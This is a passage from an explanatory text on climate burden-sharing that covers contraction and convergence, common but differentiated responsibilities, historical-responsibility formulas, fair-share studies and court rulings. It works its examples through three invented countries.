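McLaughlin shares the egalitarian aim, at least for the sake of argument, and replies that equal shares do a job that the broader view cannot. To hold a country responsible for using too much of the atmosphere, one has to reason roughly as follows:

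1. There is a limit to how much everyone together can safely emit.
2. Each party has a fair share within that limit.
3. A party that has taken more than its share owes at least some of the resulting costs.

Without a figure in step 2, nobody can show that Alta took too much. Caney has argued that polluters should pay, and has written that this presupposes some idea of fair shares. But his broader theory leaves those shares undetermined until new global institutions let people choose among different ways of meeting their energy needs. Such institutions have never existed, so the theory provides no shares for judging who overused the atmosphere in 1970.

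A defender of the broader view could calculate shares that shift over time, larger for the poor and smaller for people who have clean energy. McLaughlin sees two difficulties. The calculation would require knowing how well off each party was in every period and what other energy it could have used. And for much of industrial history, poor countries had no power stations or factories with which to turn emission rights into better lives, so no share of emissions, however large, would have made them equal. Charging countries for the harm their emissions do, instead of assigning fair shares, would conflict with the broader view's claim that tonnes differ in what they do for people, because every tonne would have the same price, whether it heated a hut or a swimming pool.

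McLaughlin concludes that an egalitarian can adopt a practical principle that departs from the ideal if it identifies who should pay without waiting for new institutions, tends to reduce inequality, and serves some other value, such as respect between nations. Equal emission rights could meet these conditions, because the countries that emitted most in the past are mostly rich today.

This is a better argument for using equal shares to measure past overuse than for using them to divide next year's allowances. Caney could accept equal shares as a measure of past overuse and still let money substitute for tonnes of emissions from now on. The argument is also hard to reconcile with contraction and convergence, the best-known scheme for introducing equal shares, which writes off past overuse and lets some overuse continue for years.

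### Moving from present shares to equal ones

That scheme is contraction and convergence, which the Global Commons Institute, a small British campaign group led by Aubrey Meyer, devised in the early 1990s. The global cap falls year by year, which is the contraction. National shares of it move from present levels to equality per person by a set date, which is the convergence. A country's share in any year is

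share = (1 − w) × past share + w × population share

and its allowance is this share of the cap. The weight w starts at 0, when the formula is the same as grandfathering, and rises to 1, when it is the same as the equal per-capita rule.

| Allowance under a cap of 2,500 (million tonnes) | Alta | Boran | Cira |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 750 | 1,400 | 350 |
| w = 0.5 | 500 | 1,200 | 800 |
| w = 1 | 250 | 1,000 | 1,250 |

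The halfway result happens to match the plan that the three governments were considering when they first appeared.

The Global Commons Institute, in *The Kyoto Protocol and the Emergence of “Contraction and Convergence”*, presented the formula as a way to resolve a deadlock. The United States wanted every country to cut emissions by the same percentage, and India wanted emission rights divided by population. In 1990 the United States had about 4% of the world's people and 25% of its carbon dioxide emissions, while India had about 15% of the people and 3% of the emissions. The institute proposed moving from the American principle to the Indian one, by 2030 in its example. It described the starting shares as proportional to national income, which in practice made them roughly proportional to present emissions.

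### The fight over the date

Two governments can accept this formula and still disagree about nearly everything that matters to them. Suppose the cap stays at 2,500 million tonnes a year for ten years and w rises by the same amount each year.

| Ten-year total (million tonnes) | Alta | Boran | Cira |
|---|---|---|---|
| No convergence | 7,500 | 14,000 | 3,500 |
| Convergence in year 10 | 4,750 | 11,800 | 8,450 |
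| Convergence in year 5 | 3,500 | 10,800 | 10,700 |
| Equal shares from year 1 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 12,500 |

Bringing the convergence date forward from year 10 to year 5 moves 2,250 million tonnes of allowances to Cira, 1,250 million from Alta and 1,000 million from Boran. At $20 a tonne, those allowances are worth $45 billion. The allowances in year 10 are the same in both cases, so Alta can truthfully say that it supports equal rights while insisting on the later date.

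A falling cap makes a late convergence date more valuable to Alta, because there are more emission rights to divide in the early years, when past shares count most. With the constant cap and convergence in year 10, past shares determine 45% of the ten-year total. If the cap instead falls evenly from 4,750 million tonnes in the first year to 2,500 million in the tenth, past shares determine 51%.

A sudden drop in the cap causes a different problem. If the cap falls straight to 2,500 million tonnes and convergence takes ten years, Cira, the poorest country, gets only 440 million tonnes in the first year. It doesn't get back to the 700 million it emits today until the fourth. It therefore has to make deep cuts at the start of a scheme meant to give it room to grow. With the gradually falling cap, its first allowance is about 840 million tonnes, which is more than it emits today.

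Supporters of the scheme saw the convergence date as the way to account for past emissions. Global Commons Institute's *Contraction & Convergence*, a collection of endorsements, quotes Rajendra Pachauri, then chairman of the UN's scientific panel on climate change, who said in 2009 that faster convergence was a way of answering claims about historic responsibility. It can answer them only in part, because even immediate convergence gives Cira no more than an equal share of the remaining emissions budget.

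### Letting poorer countries start later

In a variant called common but differentiated convergence, industrialised countries start moving towards the common level immediately. Each developing country starts only when its emissions per person reach a set percentage of the world average.

If the threshold is 80% of the world average, it is 2 tonnes per person under the 2,500-million-tonne cap. Cira, at 1.4 tonnes, can then keep emitting 700 million tonnes instead of dropping to 440 million in the first year, which leaves the other two 260 million tonnes less to share. But the threshold falls with the world average. When the average reaches 1.75 tonnes, the threshold is 1.4 tonnes, and Cira's own convergence begins even though its emissions have not risen.

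Höhne and Moltmann (2009), in *Sharing the effort under a global carbon budget*, calculated the results of both schemes for the environmental organisation WWF. They assumed that the world would cut its emissions, excluding those from forests and land use, by 80% from 1990 levels by 2050. Under plain contraction and convergence, the least developed countries would until 2020 receive rights to emit only slightly more than they were likely to emit anyway. They would have to start cutting emissions after 2025, or after 2030 under the variant. Industrialised countries would have to be about 40% below 1990 levels by 2020 under both schemes.

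The delay gave the poorest countries about five more years but hardly changed countries' final emission limits. By 2050, both schemes would require China to emit over 70% less than in 1990 and India 2–7% less, even though in 1990 most Indians were very poor and India's emissions per person were a small fraction of those in rich countries. Equal shares can require such cuts when the total being shared is small enough.

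### The campaign from Bonn to Copenhagen

African countries were the first large group of governments to support the institute's idea. In August 1997, at a session in Bonn to prepare for the Kyoto conference, they called for a global ceiling on emissions, emission rights per person and a "mutually agreed point of convergence". Their statement, reprinted by GLOBE International, also asked that the rights take full account of population growth. Basing the rights on population in a fixed year would have prevented this.

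GLOBE saw signs of support in less likely places. A month earlier, the US Senate had voted 95–0 that the United States should not sign any treaty limiting its emissions unless developing countries also took on commitments in the same period. GLOBE International argued that a treaty in which rich countries reduce their emissions while poor ones limit theirs could only mean contraction and convergence. But the senators had not mentioned equal shares and were worried about harm to the American economy. In October, a senior Chinese official, Song Jian, said that many people in China, particularly scientists, thought emission standards should be per person. GLOBE took this as a tentative sign that China was ready to join in.

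The idea came up again on the last night at Kyoto. According to GLOBE International, negotiators reached the paragraph on emissions trading at about three in the morning, and the United States insisted that everyone accept it. China and India said they could accept it only if countries first received equitable allowances per person. The African countries added that this was why they had proposed contraction and convergence. The Americans replied that they heard the call but that this was not the time to introduce such a comprehensive scheme. After a half-hour break, the chairman read out a text that left the principles and rules of trading for a later conference to define.

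Other reports support this account of the setting. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–11 December 1997* (1997) records that delegates went through the draft article by article from about one in the morning, spent much of the debate on newly inserted paragraphs about emissions trading, and finally moved these into a separate article, leaving further work for later. Oil & Gas Journal's *Kyoto conference yields treaty U.S. Congress likely to reject* blames the United States for upsetting the previous night's apparent agreement because the deal left out emissions trading. But the account of the American reply comes from GLOBE, which had a cause to promote. Even in GLOBE's version, the reply politely postponed the matter, which hardly supports GLOBE's conclusion that the argument for global equity was "finally being won".

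Endorsements followed for more than a decade. In 1998 the European Parliament voted for a plan that would start from the Kyoto targets and converge on equal emission rights per person by an agreed date in the 21st century. That year Britain's environment minister, Michael Meacher, told the House of Commons that the idea had "the attraction of equity and logic" but raised huge political and practical issues.

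The Global Commons Institute's collection includes later, more supportive statements. In 2003 Joke Waller-Hunter, who headed the UNFCCC secretariat, said that the convention's goal "inevitably requires contraction and convergence". Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's official advisory committee on climate change, told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he could not imagine a fair and feasible global deal that didn't end in roughly equal rights per person by the middle of the century. The economist Ross Garnaut made the scheme central to the international proposals in his review for Australia's prime minister and state premiers.

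The institute picked these quotations to make its case, and they differ in meaning. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, said in 2008 that she could not imagine emerging economies one day being allowed to emit more per person than industrialised countries. This would limit emissions per person in China and India, but she did not promise them an equal share or give a date for one. Turner and Garnaut were advisers, and Meacher wanted the idea considered in a review. None of these statements committed a government to handing over allowances by a set date.

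### Why no treaty used the formula

The most likely reason is that contraction and convergence gives every country a limit, and at Kyoto the developing countries would not accept any limits. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that these countries rejected even voluntary commitments because they linked emissions with development. The parties had agreed in Berlin in 1995 that the new treaty would add no commitments for developing countries, and those countries held to that agreement.

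In his speech opening the Kyoto conference, the outgoing conference president, Chen Chimutengwende of Zimbabwe, called for a fair way of apportioning emission limits, a global path for reductions and an equitable future level of emissions. All three are parts of contraction and convergence. In the same speech, he said that developing countries could not take on new commitments under the treaty. The two positions conflict, because a country has to accept a limit before anyone can tell which of its allowances are spare and can be sold.

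The United States had the opposite difficulty. It wanted limits for developing countries and a market in allowances, and the formula included both. But with 4% of the world's people and 25% of its emissions, the United States would have received allowances for only about a sixth of what it emitted, even with no cut in global emissions. It would have had to eliminate the rest or buy allowances to cover it, largely from countries that some senators already regarded as free riders. Adopting the formula therefore required each side to make the concession it had most firmly ruled out, and under the consensus rule neither could be outvoted.

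The formula also became less valuable to poor countries while they hesitated. The European Parliament's 1998 plan aimed to keep greenhouse gases below the equivalent of 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, which left a large amount of emissions to divide. By 2009 the world had used up more of that total, and governments were discussing a limit of 2°C and far lower emissions. Equal shares in 2050 now meant the cuts that Höhne and Moltmann calculated for China and India. The Danish draft leaked at Copenhagen that year proposed a deep global cut but kept shares per person unequal even in 2050.

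The formula became less and less applicable after Copenhagen because it requires a global cap that governments have agreed to divide, and the pledges under the Paris Agreement do not divide one.

### Equal shares from the first year

Researchers who assess national pledges still have to choose a formula, and some have abandoned gradual convergence, as in the *Nature Communications* paper on "discontinuous" allocations. In the invented world, a discontinuous allocation would cut Alta's allowance overnight from the 1,500 million tonnes it emits to 250 million.

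No country could cut that fast, but a country can buy allowances instead of cutting its own emissions. The formula therefore determines who pays, but not necessarily who cuts. Suppose the cap is 2,500 million tonnes, Cira goes on emitting 700 million and allowances trade at $20. Alta and Boran must then cut their combined emissions from 4,300 million tonnes to 1,800 million, whatever the formula. With equal shares from the first year, they buy 550 million allowances from Cira for $11 billion. With grandfathering, Cira has only 350 million allowances and has to buy another 350 million from them for $7 billion. Total emissions are the same in both cases, but Cira, the poorest country, is $18 billion a year better off with equal shares.

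Gradual convergence therefore spares a rich country the cost of buying extra emission rights. A parliament would be as hard to persuade to accept that cost suddenly as to accept a sudden cut in emissions, which may be why the gradual version attracted so many politicians.

Equal shares from the first year still leave out what countries emitted before then. A study for the Dutch government, which Agarwal and Narain cite, divided an emissions budget for 1950 to 2100 by population and found that the industrialised countries had used up their share by 1986.

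## Common but differentiated responsibilities: the principle and the attempts to compute it

Equal shares of future emissions take no account of what a country emitted in the past or what it can afford today. Governments included both considerations in the 1992 convention through the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR). All states have a duty to protect the climate, but how much each owes depends on its past contributions and its capabilities. Under Article 3, the parties should act on the basis of equity and their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should take the lead.

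The principle alone is not enough to calculate a country's share. Galvao Ferreira, in *Common but Differentiated Responsibilities and Respective Capabilities*, notes that no climate treaty has ever listed the criteria for deciding how countries' duties differ. In negotiations, governments have appealed to past, present and per-person emissions, financial resources, technology, institutions and stage of development, but they have not agreed on how much each should count.

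Each yardstick also requires further choices. Historical responsibility is a country's share of emissions, or of warming, since a chosen start date. A 1990 start date would leave out 58% of all emissions from the start of industrialisation to 2019, according to an estimate by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body, cited by the International Court of Justice. Capability means ability to pay, which governments can measure by national income or by income per person.

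The two reasons for treating countries differently also have different consequences over time. If rich countries owe more because they are rich, a country that becomes rich should take on more, but if they owe more because of their past emissions, a newly rich country may owe little for decades. At the 1992 Rio conference, the United States stated for the record that it accepted a leading role for developed countries because of their wealth and expertise, but that it did not accept any liability or any reduction in developing countries' responsibilities. The G77, the bloc in which most developing countries negotiate, often together with China, disagreed. These countries held that their lighter duties came at least partly from developed countries' moral responsibility for causing the problem (Rajamani, 2013, *Differentiation in the Emerging Climate Regime*).

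### Two lists in place of a formula

The negotiators of 1992 avoided these choices by listing countries by name. Annex I of the convention listed those that had to take the lead in limiting emissions: the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, and the former communist countries of Europe. Annex II listed only the OECD members, which also had to help pay for poorer countries' efforts. Parties outside Annex I counted as developing countries. The Kyoto Protocol then set emission limits for Annex I countries only.

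The lists followed no stated measure of wealth or emissions, so some placements were hard to defend. *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* (2023), a history of how the convention sorted its parties, gives the example of Turkey. As an OECD member since 1961, Turkey went on both lists and had to give financial help to developing countries. These included Saudi Arabia, where income per person was about twice Turkey's, as well as Singapore, Qatar and Kuwait.

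Correcting a list required amending the convention, and an amendment bound only the parties that accepted it. Small additions such as Monaco and Slovenia went through. Turkey refused to join the convention while it was on both lists, and reaching a compromise took nine years. When Azerbaijan and Pakistan proposed removing Turkey from the lists in 1997, the European Union and Australia wanted Turkey to promise something first. The EU also demanded commitments from every OECD member, which would have included Mexico and South Korea, both recent members. Mexico replied that joining another organisation did not change its duties under the convention. In 2001 the parties took Turkey off Annex II, left it on Annex I, and invited one another to recognise its "special circumstances".

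The larger problem was that cuts by the listed countries alone might not be enough to meet the cap. Suppose that Alta is on the list and Boran and Cira are not. Even if Alta stopped emitting altogether, the world would still emit 3,500 million tonnes a year, 1,000 million over the cap. Obligations for the listed countries alone can achieve a lot while those countries produce most of the emissions, as they did in 1992, but they achieve less as unlisted countries such as Boran grow.

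Before the 2009 Copenhagen conference, several developed countries proposed criteria to replace the lists. Australia, Japan and Turkey suggested sorting countries by income per person. Canada's criteria included population growth and the cost of cutting emissions, and the United States suggested emissions and economic development. Australia pointed out that Brazil, China, Iran, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea all had higher incomes per person than Ukraine, which was in Annex I.

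The G77 and China declared their "firm rejection" of any proposal to divide developing countries into groups. According to Rajamani, many of these countries thought this would break up their alliance and reduce their bargaining power. They also argued that it would amount to rewriting the convention. Their objections had some basis, since ranking countries by income per person ignores past emissions, the part of the principle that put the greatest burden on the countries proposing the ranking.

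### From the Senate's vote to the Paris wording

The conflict over the lists began well before China was rich. In July 1997, U.S. senators voted 95–0 for *S. Res. 98* (1997), demanding "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries alongside any new limits on Annex I countries.

The senators asked for commitments to "limit or reduce" emissions, not for equal effort, so a scheduled limit on the growth of China's emissions could have satisfied them. But the Berlin agreement of 1995 had ruled out even that. Although the resolution did not bind the president, a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Bill Clinton never submitted the Kyoto Protocol for approval. In March 2001 his successor, George W. Bush, rejected it in a letter to four senators, writing that it "exempts 80 percent of the world", including China and India, and citing the 95–0 vote.

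In 1997 this was a weak argument about fairness, because the average American emitted several times as much as the average Chinese person. It became stronger as China grew. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter around 2006, and its income per person rose from under $400 in 1992 to about $8,000 in 2015, but its duties under the lists stayed the same.

The lists began to lose importance at the Durban conference of December 2011. The European Union offered to accept a second round of Kyoto limits if everyone agreed to negotiate a new treaty covering all countries. India held out longest, agreeing only to work towards a "legal outcome", which did not have to be a binding treaty. In the final hours, after a huddle on the conference floor, India accepted "an agreed outcome with legal force".

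The negotiators in Durban could not even agree on how to mention CBDR. Developed countries wanted to add that the parties must interpret it in light of "contemporary economic realities". India and others replied that this would amend the convention. The negotiators therefore left the principle out and wrote that the new agreement would be "applicable to all" and "under the Convention", which brought in the principle by implication. Rajamani, who attended as a consultant to the UN climate secretariat, called the omission the final blow to differentiation in the rules for the years after 2020.

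That was premature, because the principle returned in the 2015 Paris Agreement with the added phrase "in the light of different national circumstances", which China and the United States had used in a joint announcement in November 2014. Each country has to submit a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and explain why it considers the pledge fair. Developed countries should still lead by setting targets to cut their economies' total emissions. Developing countries should move towards such targets over time, but the agreement does not list which countries belong to which group. Galvao Ferreira adds that it has no procedure for checking whether an individual pledge is fair.

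*Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* presents letting every country choose its own emissions limit as less of a break than it seems, because governments had been making exceptions for individual countries for years. In 1998, Iceland argued that a single new factory could sharply raise a very small economy's emissions. In 2001, the parties let such countries exclude up to 1.6 million tonnes a year from large industrial projects from their Kyoto totals. Only Iceland and Monaco gave notice that they would use the exemption. Excusing two small countries from part of a limit was still a much smaller change than letting every country choose its own.

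### Why differentiation worked for ozone

Governments had already set different duties for rich and poor countries, with far more success, in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The protocol restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs used in refrigerators and spray cans. It also set lighter duties for developing countries, but only those that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person a year. These countries could meet each deadline about ten years late. Developed countries had to give up CFCs by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

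The delay alone did not persuade China and India to join the treaty, since they expected to make refrigerators for hundreds of millions of people. In 1990 the parties agreed on a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes. Developed countries split the bill using an existing formula, the scale that the United Nations uses for membership dues. The fund started with $160 million for three years and would receive another $80 million if China and India joined, which both did. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, and a decision needs a majority of each group.

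Several things made this easier than dividing emissions. Every country had the same final target, close to zero, so countries did not have to divide a permanent allowance. The delays had end dates, unlike the exemptions for countries outside Annex I. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and they found substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out.

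Self-interest helped too. The American law professor Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites estimates that the ozone treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, largely by preventing skin cancer. For Kyoto, the estimates were $325 billion in costs and $12 billion in benefits. Such estimates are rough, but a government that believed the ozone figures would have had little reason to dispute a few hundred million dollars for China and India.

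In 2016 the parties to the ozone treaty adopted the Kigali Amendment, which limits a family of gases that warm the climate and sets two timetables for developing countries. China and most others had to freeze their use of the gases in 2024, while India, Pakistan and several hot oil-producing countries have until 2028. Developing countries had rejected this kind of division among themselves under the climate treaty. They probably accepted it here because the later group's delay had a fixed end and the treaty's fund would help both groups pay.

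### Brazil's proposal: duties in proportion to warming

The first serious attempt by a government to turn historical responsibility into a formula came from Brazil in May 1997, during the preparations for Kyoto. Brazil proposed that the industrialised countries together cut their emissions to 30% below 1990 levels by 2020. The calculation of each country's part went roughly as follows:

1. Estimate how much of each gas the country had emitted in every past year.
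2. Work out how much of that gas remained in the air, since methane disappears in about a decade and much carbon dioxide stays for centuries.
3. Calculate how much warming the gas had caused up to the chosen date.
4. Give the country a part of the joint cut equal to its share of the warming that all industrialised countries had caused.

Suppose two industrialised countries each emit 100 units a year today, but one began much earlier and has caused three quarters of their combined warming. If they must cut 60 units between them, the Brazilian method divides the cut in proportion to the warming each has caused, so the older emitter cuts 45 and the newer one 15. A formula based on present emissions would take 30 from each. Under the Brazilian method, Britain, where the industrial revolution began, would have had to cut its emissions by a much larger percentage than Japan.

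A country that missed its target would have paid $10 for each excess tonne of carbon into a fund for clean development in poor countries. At Kyoto, the negotiators turned this fund into the Clean Development Mechanism, which instead let industrialised countries buy credits from projects that reduced emissions in developing countries. They did not use the formula, which the parties passed to their scientific advisers.

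The scientists could do the calculation, but they could not settle policy choices such as which years and gases to count. *Analysing countries' contribution to climate change* (2005), by Michel den Elzen and colleagues, found that these choices affected the results more than scientific uncertainty did. Counting the carbon from cleared forests, for example, raises Brazil's own share. In 2013 Brazil asked the parties to invite the IPCC to develop a standard method for measuring historical responsibility, this time for all countries, but developed countries blocked the request.

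### Dividing the cut among the three countries

The three invented countries must cut 2,500 million tonnes between them. If they divide the cut in proportion to their past emissions, Alta must cut 1,500 million, Boran 750 million and Cira 250 million. Each country's allowance is its present emissions minus its cut. The same method works with income in place of past emissions.

| Allowance (million tonnes a year) | Alta | Boran | Cira |
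|---|---|---|---|
| Cut divided by past emissions | 0 | 2,050 | 450 |
| Cut divided by total income | 500 | 1,800 | 200 |
| Cut divided by income above $5,000 a head | 125 | 1,800 | 575 |
| For comparison: equal allowances per person | 250 | 1,000 | 1,250 |

A later start date would change the first row. Suppose Alta accounts for only 40% of emissions since that date, Boran for 45% and Cira for 15%. Alta's allowance then rises from zero to 500 million tonnes, while Boran's falls to 1,675 million and Cira's to 325 million.

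Dividing the cut in proportion to total income is hardest on Cira. It has a fifth of the world's income, so it must cut 500 million tonnes, which is 71% of its emissions. But Cira's income is large only because it has so many people, and most of that income is spent on food, housing and other necessities. A threshold of $5,000 a head excludes that part of everyone's income. The average Ciran earns $6,000 and has only $1,000 above the threshold, compared with $10,000 for the average person in Boran and $55,000 for the average Altan. Cira then has 5% of the income above the threshold, and its cut drops to 125 million tonnes.

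The other 375 million tonnes go to Alta. Boran's share of the cut stays at 40%, because its income per person equals the world average. Raising the threshold to $6,000 frees Cira from any cut and leaves Alta with no allowance. Boran gains from a higher threshold only beyond that point. Each government therefore has its own interest in the level of the threshold.

Cira gets less under the formulas in the first three rows than under equal shares, even though those formulas are meant to reflect responsibility or ability to pay. All three subtract a cut from present emissions, so they start from the present distribution, much as grandfathering does. Cira can therefore never get more than it emits today. Boran, which starts with the largest emissions, keeps at least 1,800 million tonnes under each formula.

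Greenhouse Development Rights, the best-known attempt to combine responsibility and capability, gets around this by starting from expected future emissions. Paul Baer, Tom Athanasiou, Sivan Kartha and Eric Kemp-Benedict set it out in *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework* (2008). Athanasiou and Kartha later helped expose the grandfathering hidden in fair-share studies. Their index works like this:

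1. Set a development threshold. The authors chose $7,500 per person a year, adjusted for differences in prices between countries, which was somewhat above their estimate of a global poverty line.
2. Measure capability by adding up all income above the threshold, person by person.
3. Measure responsibility by adding up emissions since 1990, leaving out those that come from consumption below the threshold.
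4. Average the country's shares of world capability and world responsibility.
5. Multiply the result by the gap between the emissions expected without climate policy and the emissions that the target allows.

If we keep the earlier figures for simplicity, Alta has 60% of the responsibility and 55% of the capability, which gives it an index of 57.5%. Boran's is 35% and Cira's is 7.5%. Suppose that without any policy, emissions in ten years would be 1,500 million tonnes in Alta, 3,200 million in Boran and 1,000 million in Cira. Together they would exceed the cap by 3,200 million tonnes. Cira has to cut 7.5% of that excess, or 240 million tonnes, so its allowance is 760 million, slightly more than it emits today. Boran's allowance is 2,080 million. Alta has to cut 1,840 million tonnes but would emit only 1,500 million, so its allowance is minus 340 million. It would have to eliminate its own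 emissions and pay for further cuts abroad.

Counting income person by person also includes the rich in poor countries. Suppose that a tenth of Cirans earn $24,000 each and the rest earn $4,000. The average is still $6,000, but the income above $5,000 comes to $950 billion instead of $500 billion, which increases Cira's obligation. All of that income belongs to the richest tenth, so the poor majority adds nothing to the obligation.

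For 2010, the index assigned 33% of the global effort to the United States, 26% to the European Union, 5.5% to China and 0.5% to India. Under its projections, China's share would reach about 15% by 2030. Unlike the lists, the index had a rule by which countries would take on more as they grew richer and emitted more. But it would have required the United States to take on a third of the global effort, and it relied on emissions forecasts, which governments have reasons to inflate. In 2013, African countries proposed that, before making pledges, the parties agree on a common set of equity indicators for judging them. The parties did not adopt the proposal.

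### How far fair-share estimates differ

Researchers have kept calculating shares without the governments' agreement. Höhne, den Elzen and Escalante compared more than forty studies in *Regional GHG reduction targets based on effort sharing* (2014). Under a strict climate target, the rich OECD countries' average allowance by 2030 was about half their 2010 emissions, but the studies varied widely.

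*A principle-based framework to determine countries' fair warming contributions* (Li, Pelz and colleagues, 2025) calculates fair shares of warming for 195 countries. It divides all the warming permitted between 1850 and 2050 among countries by population, then subtracts the warming each country has already caused. Three variants also adjust the starting shares for income per person, the interest rate on government debt, or past sales of fossil fuels.

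The same method gives very unequal results in the invented world if the three countries have together emitted 100,000 million tonnes so far and can emit 25,000 million more. Alta has a tenth of the people, so its fair share of the 125,000 million total is 12,500 million, but it has already emitted 60,000 million. It has exceeded its share by 47,500 million tonnes, about 32 years of its present emissions. Boran has 20,000 million tonnes of its share left, and Cira has 52,500 million, more than twice what the whole world can still emit.

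Li and colleagues found that, under a 1.5°C limit, between 84 and 90 countries had used up their shares of the carbon budget by 2021, depending on the variant. In their main case, these countries included 59 of the 68 that the UN ranks highest for human development and none of those it ranks lowest. China used up its share in 2021, when India still had 77% of its share left and Brazil had 8%. South Korea, which was never listed in Annex I, had 52% of its share left in 1990 and none by 2006.

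The narrow range of 84 to 90 countries overstates the agreement, because the variants shared the most disputed choices. All of them began with equal shares per person and counted past emissions against those shares. Among the factors Li and colleagues tested, the start year made the largest difference. Starting in 1990 reduced both the debts of rich countries and the remaining budgets of poor ones. Allowing 2°C of warming put China, Iran and South Africa back in credit. The interest-rate variant produced the oddest results, giving China and India smaller budgets and Russia and Iran larger ones, because it treats a government that borrows cheaply as better able to pay.

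Studies based on different principles can reach opposite conclusions. Robiou du Pont's study, which included grandfathering, had favoured the European Union over India. Li and colleagues excluded grandfathering and found that the European Union could not stay within its fair share even with the deepest cuts that are possible in climate models, while India's remaining budget was about ten times what it would emit with such cuts. Li and colleagues call political agreement on a single formula arguably impossible. They recommend that countries in deficit cut as deeply as they can at home, remove carbon from the air and help pay for cuts elsewhere.

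### What the judges decided

National courts have nevertheless used such calculations. In its 2019 Urgenda ruling, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order for the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by 2020. The figure was the lower end of a range that the IPCC had reported for Annex I countries as a group. In a 2021 ruling on Germany's climate law, the German Constitutional Court drew on a figure based on a different rule, a national carbon budget that government advisers had calculated from the country's share of world population.

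The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion of July 2025 clarifies the principle's legal meaning but does not choose between such rules. The court held that CBDR creates no new obligations but guides the interpretation of states' existing ones. In the court's view, the words that governments added in Paris did not change the principle's core, but governments did recognise that a country's status as developed or developing "is not static" and depends on its present circumstances.

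This weakens the claim that a country's place on the 1992 lists settles its duties permanently. The judges described a spectrum. The most developed states, with large past emissions and the means to make deep cuts, are at one end, and the least developed, with neither, are at the other. The judges placed between them states that had developed considerably since 1992, some of which now emit a great deal and are able to do more. They did not name any of these states.

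The court was stricter about pledges. It treated 1.5°C as the parties' main temperature goal and held that all the pledges together must be capable of meeting it. States must prepare their pledges with great care and make them as ambitious as they can. The court also held that developed countries have a binding duty to provide money to developing ones, but did not set an amount.

But a standard for the total of all pledges does not show which country has fallen short. Suppose Alta pledges to emit 500 million tonnes, the amount it would be allowed if countries shared the cut in proportion to total income. Boran pledges 2,050 million using a formula based on past emissions, and Cira pledges 575 million using one based on income above $5,000. Each country can defend its pledge with a respectable formula, but together they would emit 3,125 million tonnes, a quarter more than the cap. A judge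 could find the pledges collectively inadequate, but would need a formula to decide who must cut the extra 625 million tonnes.

### The American withdrawals

The United States, the largest historical emitter, is leaving the climate treaties. It joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020 and returned in February 2021. Its second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *Depositary Notification* (2025). President Trump announced the withdrawal from the 1992 convention that same month, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program notes, but the United States remains a party until February 2027.

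The United States sent no official delegation to COP31 in November 2026. Volcovici (2026), in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, reported that visiting lawmakers, governors and former officials promised a return to the Paris Agreement, encouraged by Democratic gains in that month's congressional elections. A future president would first have to bring the country back into the convention, since only its parties can join the agreement. American lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 approval of the convention would still be enough. Outside both treaties, the United States would still have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, because the court found that duty in customary law. This unwritten law binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

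A departure like this weakens a formula based on past emissions the most, because that formula assigns the largest cut to the country that leaves. If Alta withdraws and keeps emitting 1,500 million tonnes, Boran and Cira have only 1,000 million left under the cap. If they divide the whole cut between them in proportion to their past emissions, Boran is left with 925 million tonnes and Cira with 75 million, about a tenth of what Cira emits now. If they instead make only their original shares of the cut, world emissions fall only to 4,000 million tonnes.

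## Why parties favour the formula that suits them

Governments tend to argue for the formula that serves them best. India called for equal shares per person, Brazil for duties in proportion to each country's contribution to past warming, and the United States for limits on all countries. They could do so in good faith, because there is often more than one fair way to divide the same thing.

*On the Self-Interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations* (Lange, Löschel and colleagues, 2009) gives a simple example. Two people have to split $30, and one of them already has $10. They could take $15 each, or the person with $10 could take another $10 and leave $20 for the other, so that both end up with $20. Both divisions are equal in some respect, but the person who already has $10 has a reason to prefer the first, and the other person has a reason to prefer the second. They disagree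 about whether the original $10 counts, much as governments disagree about whether to count emissions from before 1990.

### Four rules and their apparent supporters

Lange and colleagues compared four rules to find out whether governments' fairness arguments depend on what each rule would cost them. Equal allowances per person and equal percentage cuts (grandfathering) divide emission allowances, while the polluter-pays and ability-to-pay rules divide the cost of cutting emissions. Under polluter pays, a country's share of the world's cost equals its share of current emissions, and under ability to pay it equals its share of world income.

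They used data from the POLES energy model to project what each rule would cost four parties in 2020 if the world emitted 15% less than it otherwise would. The parties were the European Union, the United States, Russia, and the G77 together with China. They assumed that countries trade allowances, so the world's total cost is the same under every rule. A negative cost means a party earns more from selling allowances than it spends on cutting emissions.

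In 2004 the team also emailed a questionnaire to about 1,500 people involved in climate policy, and 230 replied. The team asked them how strongly each of the four parties would support each rule. In the table, the first figure is the projected cost as a percentage of national income. The figure in brackets is the share of respondents who expected the party to support the rule to a high or very high degree.

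| | EU | United States | Russia | G77 and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allowances per person | 0.334 (40.1%) | 0.687 (35.7%) | 0.749 (31.4%) | −0.423 (59.5%) |
| Equal percentage cuts | 0.064 (50.9%) | 0.072 (60.8%) | 0.047 (54.3%) | 0.042 (29.1%) |
| Polluter pays | 0.044 (78.2%) | 0.062 (41.0%) | 0.081 (42.7%) | 0.055 (61.0%) |
| Ability to pay | 0.056 (55.7%) | 0.056 (29.8%) | 0.056 (52.8%) | 0.056 (65.5%) |

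The EU fits the theory exactly. Polluter pays is its cheapest rule and has the most expected support, and expected support for the other three rules falls as their cost rises. Russia fits too. Equal percentage cuts are its cheapest rule and have the most expected support, while equal allowances per person are its most expensive and have the least.

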